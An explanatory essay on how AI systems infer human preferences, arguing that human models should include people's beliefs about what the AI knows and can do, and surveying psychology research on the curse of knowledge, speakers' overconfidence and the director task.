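# How people misjudge what AI systems know, and how this misleads AI systems that infer preferences

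## What an AI system must assume about the person it learns from

Reward inference, or preference inference, means working out what a person wants from what they say, do, choose or correct. AI engineers took it up because goals are hard to write down by hand. They usually state a goal as a *reward function*, which gives each possible outcome a number. The machine then searches for behaviour that scores well, and anything the designer forgot to include doesn't affect the score. Learning the function from people avoids some of these problems. A self-driving car can learn from recordings of human drivers. Chatbot developers can show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An assistant that books travel may have only the customer's request to learn from.

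Behaviour alone is never enough to determine what someone wants. A driver who brakes late may enjoy speed or may have misjudged the distance. To choose between such explanations, an AI system needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's wants lead to the behaviour it observes. A mismatch between that assumption and how people actually behave is a *misspecification*. Most human models leave out people's beliefs about what the system already knows and can do, although these beliefs shape nearly everything people tell it. The beliefs are often wrong, and a system that overlooks this will misinterpret instructions and ratings that made sense given what the person believed.

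### Bayes' rule and the noisy chooser

The usual method treats possible wants as rival hypotheses and behaviour as evidence about them. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | u) ∝ P(u | θ) × P(θ)

θ (theta) stands for one candidate set of wants, and u for what the person did, which may be a sentence, a rating or a turn of the wheel. P(θ) is the *prior*, the probability of those wants before the learner has seen u. P(u | θ) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with those wants would do u. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of those wants after the learner has seen u. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner calculates the right-hand side for every candidate, then scales the results to add up to one.

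The human model sits in the likelihood. Most researchers fill it with the noisy-choice rule, which also goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

P(u | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(u, θ))

Q(u, θ) is the value of doing u, including its later consequences, for someone with wants θ. The exponential function, exp, turns values into positive weights, so people favour better options but never quite rule out worse ones. β (beta) sets how strongly they favour the better options. If two options differ in value by one unit, a person picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. As β grows without limit, the share approaches 100%.

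The rule covers more than obvious choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a learner can also treat demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching the robot off as choices. To do so, it needs to know which options the person had and what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot should conclude that the person preferred stopping it to letting it do whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues pointed out that nobody observes the full set of options behind such a choice, and a learner that guesses the set wrongly may infer the wrong reward. They also justified the rule by showing that if all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, the noisy-choice rule is the distribution that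 adds the fewest assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that when there are only two options, the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Both the robot watching a driver and the chatbot trained on ratings therefore depend on the same assumption, that a person knows what is valuable and picks it, with some mistakes.

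### The missing variable

Q(u, θ) hides an assumption. Whether it is worth typing six more words to an assistant depends on what the assistant would do without them, and the person doesn't know that. They act on what they believe. Call those beliefs b, and the rule becomes

P(u | θ, b) ∝ exp(β × Q(u, θ, b))

where Q is now the value of u as the person reckons it, given b. The learner can't see b any more than it can see θ. It therefore has to consider each possible b, weight it by its probability, and add up:

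P(θ | u) ∝ P(θ) × Σ P(u | θ, b) × P(b | θ), summing over b

An ordinary human model is the special case in which the designer has fixed b at a single value, usually without writing it down.

Some human models already include a belief term. Cognitive scientists describe observers who infer a person's goal and beliefs together from a series of actions. The general formula in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) includes both, although the model then assumes for simplicity that the person sees the world exactly as it is. Roboticist Anca Dragan's slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a similar method for people who misunderstand the machinery they operate, in which the robot updates its estimates of what the person wants and what they misunderstand at the same time. In both cases the beliefs concern the world, but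 people also readily form beliefs about the machine itself, on slight evidence. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) reported that people who watch a robot arm move draw conclusions about how confident it is and how heavy its load is.

It helps to separate three things that b may contain, since they distort behaviour in different ways.

A *knowledge belief* is what a person thinks the AI knows about the facts, the context or the person's own wishes. A patient who writes "the pain is back" to a health chatbot assumes that it still has last week's conversation. If it doesn't, the message leaves out nearly everything the chatbot needs to know, and the chatbot can't tell this from the wording.

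A *capability belief* is what a person thinks the AI can do, or how well it will act. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who labels training data by comparing two clips of a car. In one clip the car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a long road well inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly and much worse for one that sometimes drifts, so the right label depends on how well the car will drive after training. Dandekar and colleagues add the labeller's belief about this to the preference formula. They score each action as if the agent will afterwards behave as the labeller imagines, whereas an earlier model scored it as if the agent would behave perfectly.

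A labeller's beliefs about the car can greatly change their choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cliff road is worth +1 if the car gets through and −1 if it doesn't, the inland road is worth 0, and β is 3. A labeller who thinks the car will get through 95% of the time values the cliff road at 0.9 and prefers it in about 94% of comparisons. A labeller who puts the figure at 40% values it at −0.2 and prefers it in about 35%. Both want the same thing, but a learner that ignores b would infer that the first labeller cares less about the car going off the cliff.

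A *dynamics belief* is a person's belief about what actions will do in an environment, no matter who takes them. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia. Someone steering a simulated spacecraft may fire the thrusters too late and overshoot the landing pad, and an observer who assumes that the pilot understands the physics will infer that the pilot meant to land past the pad. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) treated such behaviour as close to optimal under the physics the person believes in, so they attributed the error to the person's beliefs rather than their goals.

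An evaluator can also be mistaken about what the AI has already done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a robot hand that hovers in front of a ball and appears on camera to be holding it, so the evaluator approves of a grasp that never happened. The three kinds of belief above, about what the AI knows, what it can do and how the world will respond, can each be wrong even when the evaluator saw everything correctly.

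### Reading what people leave out

The damage from a wrong b depends on how much the learner reads into the person's behaviour. In a *literal reading*, the learner takes behaviour at face value, without assuming that the person chose it to inform the learner. In *pragmatic inference*, the learner does assume this, so it also draws conclusions from what the person left out.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between literal and pragmatic interpretation with a standard example from linguistics. Alice tells Bob that she ate some of the cookies. Literally, this is true whether she ate one or all of them. Bob understands "some but not all" because he reasons that if she had eaten them all, she would have said so. The formal model has a literal listener who knows only what words mean, a speaker who uses the noisy-choice rule to pick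 the most informative sentence for that listener, and a pragmatic listener who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker. The pragmatic listener learns more than the literal one only by assuming something about how the speaker chooses her words. Sumers and colleagues stress that Bob will therefore draw wrong conclusions if his assumptions about Alice are wrong.

That assumption includes what the speaker knows. Suppose someone reports that John ate some of the pizza. If she looked into the box, a listener can infer that some pizza is left. If she saw only a plate with crumbs, she couldn't tell whether he had eaten all of it, so the listener can't infer much from her not saying "all". *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through this example. The inference also depends on what the speaker thinks the *listener* knows, and this is where AI assistants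 make mistakes.

People leave out what they take to be *common ground*, meaning what two parties both know, and know that they both know. Between old friends this works well. It fails when one side counts something as shared that the other has never heard, and people lean towards that mistake. The *curse of knowledge* is the tendency to overestimate how much others know of what one knows oneself. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, who studied informed people predicting the forecasts of uninformed ones, put it in a formula:

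estimate of the other's forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × the other's real forecast

When w is 0, the person sets their private knowledge aside completely, and when w is 1, they act as if everyone had it. Suppose a traveller is certain that they hate overnight flights, while an assistant that knows nothing about them puts the chance of this at 50%. If w is 0.5, the traveller will guess that the assistant puts it at 75%, and so will see less reason to mention the dislike than there actually is.

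### A flight and a silence

A user asks an assistant for the cheapest flight, which leaves at 11 pm and lands at dawn. Half of all users hate overnight flights (A-users) and half don't mind them (N-users). An A-user who thinks the assistant doesn't know about the dislike mentions it 90% of the time. An A-user who thinks it does know mentions it 10% of the time. An N-user never mentions it. The noisy-choice rule can produce both percentages from the same preferences by changing only b, the user's belief about what the assistant knows. For the A-user who thinks the assistant doesn't know, β times the advantage of speaking up is about 2.2, since a few seconds of typing may prevent a bad night. For the A-user who thinks it does know, typing brings no benefit, and the figure is about −2.2.

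This user says nothing about overnight flights. What should the assistant conclude?

Of 200 hypothetical users, 100 are type A and 100 are type N. An assistant that assumes users know it is ignorant expects 90 of the A-users to speak up, and the other 10 to stay silent along with all 100 N-users. Since 10 of the 110 silent users would be type A, it estimates a 9% chance that a silent user is type A.

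Suppose each user in fact has a 0.7 probability of believing that the assistant knows, perhaps because they told the same company's app last year. Of the 100 A-users, 70 then believe the assistant knows, and 63 of those stay silent. The other 30 believe it doesn't, and 3 of those stay silent. A-users therefore make up 66 of the 166 silent users, so the right figure is 40%. The silence is also evidence about b, because 80% of silent users think the assistant knows, compared with 70% of all users.

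An assistant that infers nothing from silence stays at the prior of 50%, which is off by 10 points, compared with 31 points for the assistant that tried to interpret the silence.

Whether such an error matters depends on what the assistant does next. Suppose wrongly booking an overnight flight causes a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, and needlessly avoiding one causes a loss of 20. If p is the probability of A, the expected loss is 100p from booking the overnight flight and 20(1 − p) from avoiding it. Booking is better only when p is below 1/6, or about 17%. The first assistant puts p at 9%, so it wrongly books the overnight flight. Across the 166 silent users, this causes a total loss of 6,600, whereas avoiding the overnight flights would have caused a loss of 2,000. The literal reader puts p at 50%, so it avoids the overnight flights and does as well as a reader with the right figure.

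If every user knew the assistant to be ignorant, 9% would be the right answer, and the literal reader's caution would lose 2,000 across the 110 silent users, where booking would lose 1,000. So with these numbers the literal reader risks losing 1,000, and the overconfident pragmatic reader risks losing 4,600. The posterior crosses the 1-in-6 line when the chance that the user thinks the assistant knows reaches one in eight. Above that chance the assistant should avoid the overnight flight, so it has very little room to assume that users know it is ignorant.

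Below roughly a 40% chance that the user thinks the assistant knows, 9% is closer to the truth than 50%, though other numbers would change that threshold. Still, the same pattern appears in other work. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a speaker gave advice meant for a single decision, and a pragmatic listener who took it as advice for a longer run of decisions did worse than a literal one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied *pedagogic behaviour*, in which a person acts partly to teach an observer what they want. They found that mistaking pedagogic behaviour for literal behaviour is safer than the reverse.

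Lowering β can't explain how often A-users stay silent, although engineers often handle odd behaviour this way, on the theory that people are erratic. Even with β at 0, an A-user who thinks the assistant ignorant would stay silent half the time, but real A-users stay silent 66% of the time. They have a reason to stay silent, and random mistakes can't reproduce its effect. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues more generally that human feedback contains systematic biases that a single fixed β can't represent. The choice rule that uses β is still widely used. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to people who are still discovering their own preferences, but adds a separate assumption about how their estimates improve, because the rule by itself describes only a failure to pick the best option.

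### When the user says too much

People can also underrate an assistant and spell out the obvious. A user whose last few chatbots ignored half of every request might type, "The CHEAPEST flight. I mean the lowest price, do NOT pick an expensive one!" The word "cheapest" was already clear. An assistant that assumes the user trusts it to understand a plain sentence will likely conclude from the emphasis that this person cares about money far more than most.

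Suppose that 20% of users are extreme savers, who would accept two extra stops to save 15 dollars, and that the rest would hate the trip. Among users who trust the assistant, 80% of the extreme savers and 10% of the others write emphatically. An emphatic message from one of these users therefore raises the probability that the user is an extreme saver from 20% to 67%, and the assistant books the flight with two extra stops. Among users who think they must shout to get anything done, 95% of the extreme savers and 70% of the others write emphatically, so the same message raises the probability only to 25%. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, an assistant that wrongly assumes such a user trusts it books the wrong flight. It reads too much into the emphasis because of the same wrong value of b that made it read too much into silence in the overnight case.

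People make inferences of this kind from each other's words. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, gave readers short stories in which one character tells another something that hardly needs saying, such as "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers marked how often John usually pays on a slider from "never" to "always", and other readers did the same without seeing the remark. The first of three experiments had 700 participants and 24 stories. Readers who saw the remark tended to conclude that John does not usually pay, since otherwise nobody would have bothered to mention it. To make sense of the speaker, they revised what they had assumed was common ground.

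The inference depended largely on emphasis. It was far less likely when the sentence ended in a full stop than when it had an exclamation mark or began with "oh yeah, and". Spoken stress also strengthens it, according to *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning*. These experiments show that emphatic redundancy changes what people infer about a stranger's habits, but they don't show how much a machine would overestimate a preference.

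Developers who write instructions for language models have had a similar problem. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had been overconstraining its coding tool, Claude Code. Single requests contained conflicting instructions, such as "DO NOT add comments" alongside an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate. The model could usually work out what the user meant, but doing so took more reasoning.

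*Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's prompting guide that is closer to the flight example. Developers had learned to write lines like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because earlier models used their tools too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may respond to the same lines by using the tools too often, so Anthropic advises toning the language down. The guide attributes the change to newer models responding more strongly to their instructions, which is not quite the same as inferring a strong preference. But the developer's error is still an outdated belief about what the model can do. The capitals were written for a weaker model, and the newer one cannot detect that.

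## People assume that others know what they know (1989 to 2022)

The weight w in the formula for the curse of knowledge comes from a trading game. Psychologists already knew about *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Economists could object that the people in those studies had no money at stake, no chance to learn from their mistakes and no market in which those mistakes would count against them. Camerer and colleagues designed their experiment to meet these objections.

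First, 51 students at the Wharton business school predicted the 1980 earnings of eight real but obscure companies. They read an analyst's report on each company and its earnings for the previous ten years, and earned a dollar for every prediction within 10% of the actual figure. Two months later, two groups of nine other students received the same reports, plus the actual 1980 earnings. These students traded certificates that paid out the first group's average prediction, so they did best by ignoring the actual earnings.

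One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows why this is hard. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cost the company about 30 cents a share in 1979 and would probably cost it less in 1980. Anyone who knows the 1980 figure can see that those 30 cents explain nearly the whole rise, and may think any careful reader would have predicted it. But to a reader who doesn't know the figure, the remark about the acquisition is just one of many in the report.

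Prices settled between the first group's prediction, where w is 0, and the actual earnings, where w is 1. To measure the effect of trading, Camerer and colleagues had 32 business students in Chicago make the same guesses alone, for money. Thirteen of them were told the right answer after every guess, but they were as biased as the rest. Traders showed about half as much bias as these individuals, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders made slightly more than their share of bids and offers, which may have reduced the other traders' bias. A person typing a request to an assistant isn't trading with anyone, so the bias of the students who guessed alone is the better guide to that person's bias.

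Camerer and colleagues also ran a control that many later studies lack. They asked 31 other students who didn't know the 1980 earnings to guess the first group's predictions, and these guesses were not biased. The bias therefore came from the extra information, not from a general difficulty in predicting other people's predictions.

### Tapped songs and muffled words

The best-known demonstration is weaker evidence, because it comes from an unpublished dissertation that most people know only from summaries. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. Listeners recognised 3 of 120 songs, or 2.5%, whereas the tappers had predicted 50%, according to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2021). The listeners heard only knocking, without the tune that the tappers could hear in their heads.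 However, 50% is also what people tend to say when they have no idea, which makes the tappers' prediction harder to interpret.

Later published experiments on hindsight bias for sounds dealt with that second problem. In one, 78 undergraduates heard recordings of common words with the higher frequencies filtered out, and identified 19% of the words. When they heard a word clearly before the muffled version, they guessed that 54% of their peers would recognise the muffled version alone. The researchers then made the words easier, so that listeners could identify about half. If people had simply been saying 50%, they would now have been right, but their guesses rose and were again far too high. A warning about the bias made no detectable difference, although only seven people received it.

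Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, measured how much of such an overestimate comes from knowing the answer. They showed 66 business students short clips that alternated between two nearly identical photographs. In one pair, the only difference was that a helicopter's shadow disappeared. About 20% of students who had no hint spotted the difference. Students without a hint guessed that 30% of their uninformed classmates would spot it, and students who knew the answer guessed 58%. Students without a hint therefore overestimated by about 10 points, and knowing the answer added about 28 more.

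This gives a rough value for w. A student who assumed that everyone knew the answer would have guessed 100%. Knowing the answer raised the average guess by 28 of the 70 points between 30% and 100%, so w is about 0.4. The w of 0.5 invented for the traveller in the flight example therefore wasn't far-fetched, although w surely differs from task to task.

People also don't seem to realise that knowing the answer harms their predictions. Loewenstein and colleagues offered the students the answer to one clip for 50 cents before they made a prediction that could earn them up to $10. Nineteen of the 66 bought it, and none of them earned anything from that prediction. Those who declined earned $1.49 on average.

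In a further experiment, 59 students chose in each of six rounds whether to be paid according to the guess of an informed or an uninformed predictor. The share choosing an informed predictor was 22% in the first round, rose to 37% in the second, and fell to 19% in the last, after students had begun to learn how many people spotted the difference. The fall from the third round onwards was statistically significant, but the final share was close to the first. The students were learning whose guesses to trust, which is easier than learning to correct their own.

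### Speakers who think they are clear

In conversation, only the speaker knows what they intend to say. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly gave speakers sentences such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", in which either person could be cycling, and asked them to convey one meaning through their voice. Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the real figure was 61%.

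Keysar and Henly also asked 37 people who overheard the speakers to make the same estimate. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported that their estimate was 56%. The overhearers had been told the intended meaning, yet they didn't systematically overestimate, so part of the speakers' error must come from being the one who speaks. Keysar compared it to the feeling that a lottery ticket is more likely to win if you picked the numbers yourself, according to the University of Chicago Chronicle. Speakers overestimated less when the ambiguity lay in a single word with two meanings, apparently because they realised that tone of voice wouldn't help.

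Written messages carry no tone of voice. In experiments on e-mail, Justin Kruger and colleagues (2005) found that people who wrote sarcastic messages overestimated how well readers would detect the sarcasm, which the writers could "hear" as they typed. Readers also overestimated how well they understood the messages. The curse of knowledge can't explain the readers' mistake, because they had no private knowledge of what the writer meant.

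People overestimate how much better someone close to them will understand them than a stranger will. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) had speakers say ten ambiguous phrases to someone close to them and to two strangers, all sitting with their backs to each other. Each phrase had four possible meanings, so a listener who guessed would get 2.5 right on average. Among 60 students who came in pairs of friends, speakers expected their friend to do much better than the strangers, but friends did only marginally better. Among 24 couples married for 14 years on average, speakers rated their confidence that their spouse understood them at 6.3 out of 10, against 5.0 for strangers, but spouses did no better than strangers.

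*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) used the same kind of phrase to test listeners who didn't know the language. The participants were 240 native Mandarin speakers in 120 pairs, and each speaker said 12 phrases. One was "What have you been up to?", which could express suspicion of an affair or a friendly interest. Later, 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings. They could read the phrases and the four possible meanings in English, so they only had to judge the tone of voice. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

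| Listeners | Correct answers | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Mandarin speakers | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Americans with no Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% |

The speakers did take the listener into account. Their estimate was 20 points lower for the Americans, while the actual figure was only 9 points lower, so their overestimate shrank from 26 points to 15. Even 15 points may exaggerate the remaining bias, because speakers gave a yes-or-no answer for each phrase, and tossing a coin would also have produced an estimate of about 50%.

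How sure people were was only weakly related to whether the listener was right, with an average correlation never above 0.23. In the Mandarin pairs, both people thought the message had got through 61% of the time. In about half of those cases it hadn't, and neither person would have had a reason to check. Listeners who know a little may overestimate their understanding more than those who know nothing. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated theirs more when listening to Spanish than to a distant variety of Chinese.

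In the experiments with four-way phrases, the listener couldn't ask what the speaker meant, so *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* applies its results more confidently to e-mails, notes and other one-way messages than to conversation. An instruction to an AI assistant is also a one-way message until the assistant asks a question.

### The violin in the wrong box

An influential result from Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) has held up less well. They told students a story about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another box, then rearranges the boxes so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look in each box first. Vicki knows nothing about the move, so whether participants know where the violin went shouldn't affect their estimates. But those who knew it was in the red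 box gave that box a 34% chance, compared with 23% among those who knew only that it was in some other box. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults, like young children, let their own knowledge affect their reasoning about what someone else believes.

The original study had about 50 people in each group. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the test seven times, with about 1,900 people in the two groups that matter most. The difference was clearly significant in two of the seven experiments, borderline in a third, and slightly in the opposite direction in the first. Their pooled estimate was 0.20 standard deviations (about 5 percentage points), compared with 0.47 (about 11 points) in the original.

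In one of the two experiments with a clear effect, participants may have rated the red box highly because it stood in the old spot, rather than because they knew where the violin was. Participants who knew that the violin was in a *purple* box also rated the red box higher than the uninformed group did. So did participants whose version of the story never mentioned anyone moving the violin.

Abutto (2023), *Replication of study ‘The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs’*, tested another 374 participants and found 24% against 20%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combining this result with the original study and two other replications again gave a difference of about 5 points, with a plausible range of 1 to 8. The effect is probably real but small, and single studies of ordinary size will often miss it.

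The bias is much better established when people judge how easy something is for others. People who know the answer overestimate how many others will recognise a muffled word or spot a vanishing shadow, and speakers overestimate how clear they are. These findings come from several samples, with gaps of 10 to 35 points. When a story states what a character has and hasn't seen, adults mostly keep track of it. A user who leaves an important fact out of a request is more like the tapper than someone reading about Vicki, because nothing in the situation reminds them that the assistant doesn't know it.

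### What learning does to the estimate

The studies above compare people who know something with people who don't. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, followed the same people while they learned. In the first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one without studying it. They went through the list three times. Another 100 students, who had not studied the questions, got 44% right.

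The participants' own scores rose from 43% in the first round to 88% in the third. Their average estimate for others rose only from 53% to 57%, so they discounted most of what they had just learned. They also became worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, as the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

In the second experiment, participants saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. Their overestimates grew across rounds only for those questions. Yet they were better at telling easy questions from hard ones when they had seen the answers. People who see a surprising answer can infer that few others will know it, as Loewenstein and colleagues had also pointed out. The solution to a visual puzzle has the opposite effect, because once you have seen it, it is hard to imagine missing it.

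These studies seem to disagree about whether feedback helps, partly because the feedback differed. Tullis and Feder told people the answers to the questions, which added to the knowledge that caused their misjudgments. Camerer and colleagues told people how far off their guesses were, which made no difference over eight companies. Loewenstein and colleagues told participants the real success rate on the same kind of task several times, and the participants changed their choices somewhat. Users of AI assistants rarely get feedback that clear. If an assistant books the wrong flight, the user may never find out that the reason was a sentence missing from their request.

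Unlike most people, Tullis and Feder's participants could remember learning the answers a few minutes earlier, so they knew which answers others might not know. Tullis and Feder expect a stronger bias once people forget where they learned something. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a workplace example in which experts on a telephone headset were worse than moderately experienced users at predicting how long beginners would need to learn it. Someone who has hated overnight flights for twenty years is more like those experts than like Tullis and Feder's participants.

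### Why it happens, and what to expect with an unfamiliar partner

Researchers disagree about the cause, and the answer matters for AI because the explanations make different predictions about a partner who is unlike oneself.

According to the *anchoring* account, people start from their own point of view and then adjust it for the other person. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop too early. Savitsky and colleagues think that people adjust less for friends because they assume that friends see things as they do. They tracked listeners' eye movements to test this. People should adjust more for a partner who is obviously different from them, which should reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

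According to the *fluency* account, when an answer comes to mind quickly, people mistakenly conclude that the question itself is easy, and so easy for everyone. The answer feels just as easy whoever the partner is, so on this account alone an unfamiliar partner should make little difference. The bias should weaken only if people notice that the answer feels easy because they have learned it.

The third possibility is that people sensibly use themselves as evidence. Suppose that half of all trivia questions are easy, so that 90% of people know the answer, and half are hard, so that 10% do. If you already know an answer, there is a 90% chance that the question is easy, so it isn't a bias to expect 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of people like you to know it as well. But if you have just read the answer on a card, knowing it isn't evidence about what anyone else knows, and the right estimate is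 50%. Your knowledge is also no evidence about a partner whose knowledge is unrelated to yours. In such cases, sensible people should rely less on themselves, and any remaining mistakes should come from having no better evidence.

Tullis and Feder's results support this view on one point. As their participants learned the answers, their own performance became a worse guide to what novices knew, and they reduced their reliance on it by at least as much as they should have. In the last experiment, with 352 students, some had to answer each question before estimating how others would do, which made them rely more on their own knowledge. These students told easy questions from hard ones about as well as those who estimated first, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47. If relying too much on their own knowledge were the main problem, the students who estimated first should have done better. But this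 result concerns only how well people rank questions by difficulty. Tullis and Feder say they can't determine from their data why people overestimate what others know on average, and estimates in both groups rose strongly with the number of times people had studied an answer.

The evidence on unfamiliar partners is mixed. The Mandarin speakers lowered their estimates for Americans, which fits both anchoring and sensibly using oneself as evidence, and is hard to explain by fluency alone. However, *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* reports three experiments in which participants showed the bias when reasoning about members of their own group, outsiders and non-human characters. The bias was slightly smaller for more distant characters, but the difference was not significant, even when the results were combined. Because the bias is already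 small in false-belief stories, a change in its size would be difficult to detect.

In a human model, w may therefore depend on how the AI system comes across to the user. If the anchoring account is right, users will explain less to an assistant they think of as an old colleague than to one they think of as a foreign machine, even if both assistants know the same things.

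## How far people adjust to a partner's knowledge (1996 to 2021)

People in conversation have to allow for what the listener knows while choosing their next word. In *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, Horton and Keysar (1996) asked whether speakers consider common ground, the knowledge they share with the listener, from the start or only as a later check. *Common Ground*, a University of Edinburgh course page, illustrates the logic with a speaker describing the larger of two triangles. Saying "the big triangle" helps if the listener can also see the smaller one. If only the speaker can see it, "the triangle" is enough, and "big" refers to a comparison the listener can't make. Speakers with unlimited time said "big" only when both people could see both triangles. When speakers had to hurry, what the listener could see had no detectable effect on their descriptions. Horton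 and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan a description without considering the listener, then check it against common ground.

### The director task

The best-known experiments test listeners. *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) used the *director task* to track eye movements. In this task, two people sit on opposite sides of an upright four-by-four frame of slots that hold everyday objects. Most slots are open on both sides, but a few are closed on one side, so only the listener can see what is in them. The other person, the director, has a picture of how the objects should end up and tells the listener what to move. The director was a research assistant following a script, although listeners thought the roles had been assigned at random.

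One frame held three candles of different sizes, with the smallest in a slot that the director couldn't see into. The director told the listener to move "the small candle". The director could only mean the smaller of the two candles in open slots, but the listener could also see the hidden candle, which fitted the words best. In a control version, a toy monkey replaced the hidden candle, so the instruction fitted only one object.

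The 20 listeners knew what the director could see, because they had swapped roles for a practice round. Even so, they looked at the hidden candle on average 584 milliseconds before the right one. They settled on the right one about 1.4 seconds later on average than in the control version, though a few very slow trials inflate that figure, and the medians differ by 0.7 seconds. Listeners reached for the hidden object in 23% of trials and moved it in 17%, while nobody reached for the monkey in the control version.

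Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment in case some listeners had lost track of which slots the director could see. This time, 40 new listeners placed the hidden objects in the blocked slots themselves, but still reached for them in 20% of trials. The researchers concluded that listeners sometimes consider objects the speaker can't know about, then use their knowledge of the speaker's view to correct the mistake.

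Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) went further and had listeners put the hidden object in an opaque bag. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, summarise the results: listeners tried to move the hidden object in 30% of cases, 71% of listeners did so at least once in four opportunities, and none did in the control condition. The 71% doesn't mean that most listeners made mistakes often, because if every listener had a 30% chance of a mistake each time, 76% would make at least one in four attempts. About 35% would make two or more. The actual figure was 46%, so mistakes were somewhat concentrated in particular people or particular sets of objects.

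Researchers still use the task. *Combined eye tracking and electroencephalography during referential selection in dyadic interaction* adds recordings of brain activity, and *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) applies the task to AI models that process images.

### Listeners who adjust early

Other experiments found that listeners use the speaker's perspective almost at once. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) had a speaker ask listeners to put a blue circle "above the red triangle" when there were two red triangles. When the speaker and listener could both see both triangles, listeners looked at each equally often. When the speaker could see only one, listeners favoured that one from the earliest moments, although they still looked at the triangle hidden from the speaker more than at an unrelated hidden object.

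From the listener's side, however, these instructions fitted two objects equally well. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, pointed out that such ambiguity might itself prompt listeners to think about what the speaker can see. *Perspective-taking across cultures* explains a conflict between studies in the same way. In its version of the director task, Taiwanese adults were as egocentric as British adults, whereas earlier work on cultural differences had found no such errors in listeners' actions. The director in the earlier work gave ambiguous instructions, while the instructions in the newer study best fitted the wrong object, so listeners had no reason to suspect a problem.

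Heller and colleagues therefore designed an instruction that was unambiguous once the listener had heard all of it. The frame held a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, and the speaker said "pick up the big duck". People usually say "big" to distinguish an object from a smaller one of the same kind. If the speaker can see all four objects, "big" could refer to the big duck or the big box, so the listener has to wait for the noun. But if the small box is hidden from the speaker, they see only one box and have no reason to call it big. A listener who takes this into account can pick out the duck on hearing "big", while an egocentric listener, who relies only on their own view of both boxes, still has to wait.

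When the speaker couldn't see the small box, the 16 listeners looked at the duck before the word "duck" could have guided them. They were not significantly slower than when the frame contained no second pair. They still took some notice of the hidden objects, because once they had identified the duck, they looked at the hidden object more often if it was the small box than if it was something unrelated, such as a bar of soap.

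Heller and colleagues also criticised the original task because the hidden object matched the instruction too well. The hidden candle was the smallest, so it best fit "the small candle", and the hidden block was on the bottom row, so it best fit "the bottom block". A fairer test would use two objects that fit the words equally well. Hawkins and Goodman tested this criticism by repeating the 2003 experiment online with 14 pairs. None of the six listeners who heard "glasses" chose the hidden glasses case, but six of the eight who heard "eraser" chose the hidden pencil eraser over the board eraser. In this and a follow-up experiment, how well the words fit one object relative to the other explained about half of the variation in errors between items.

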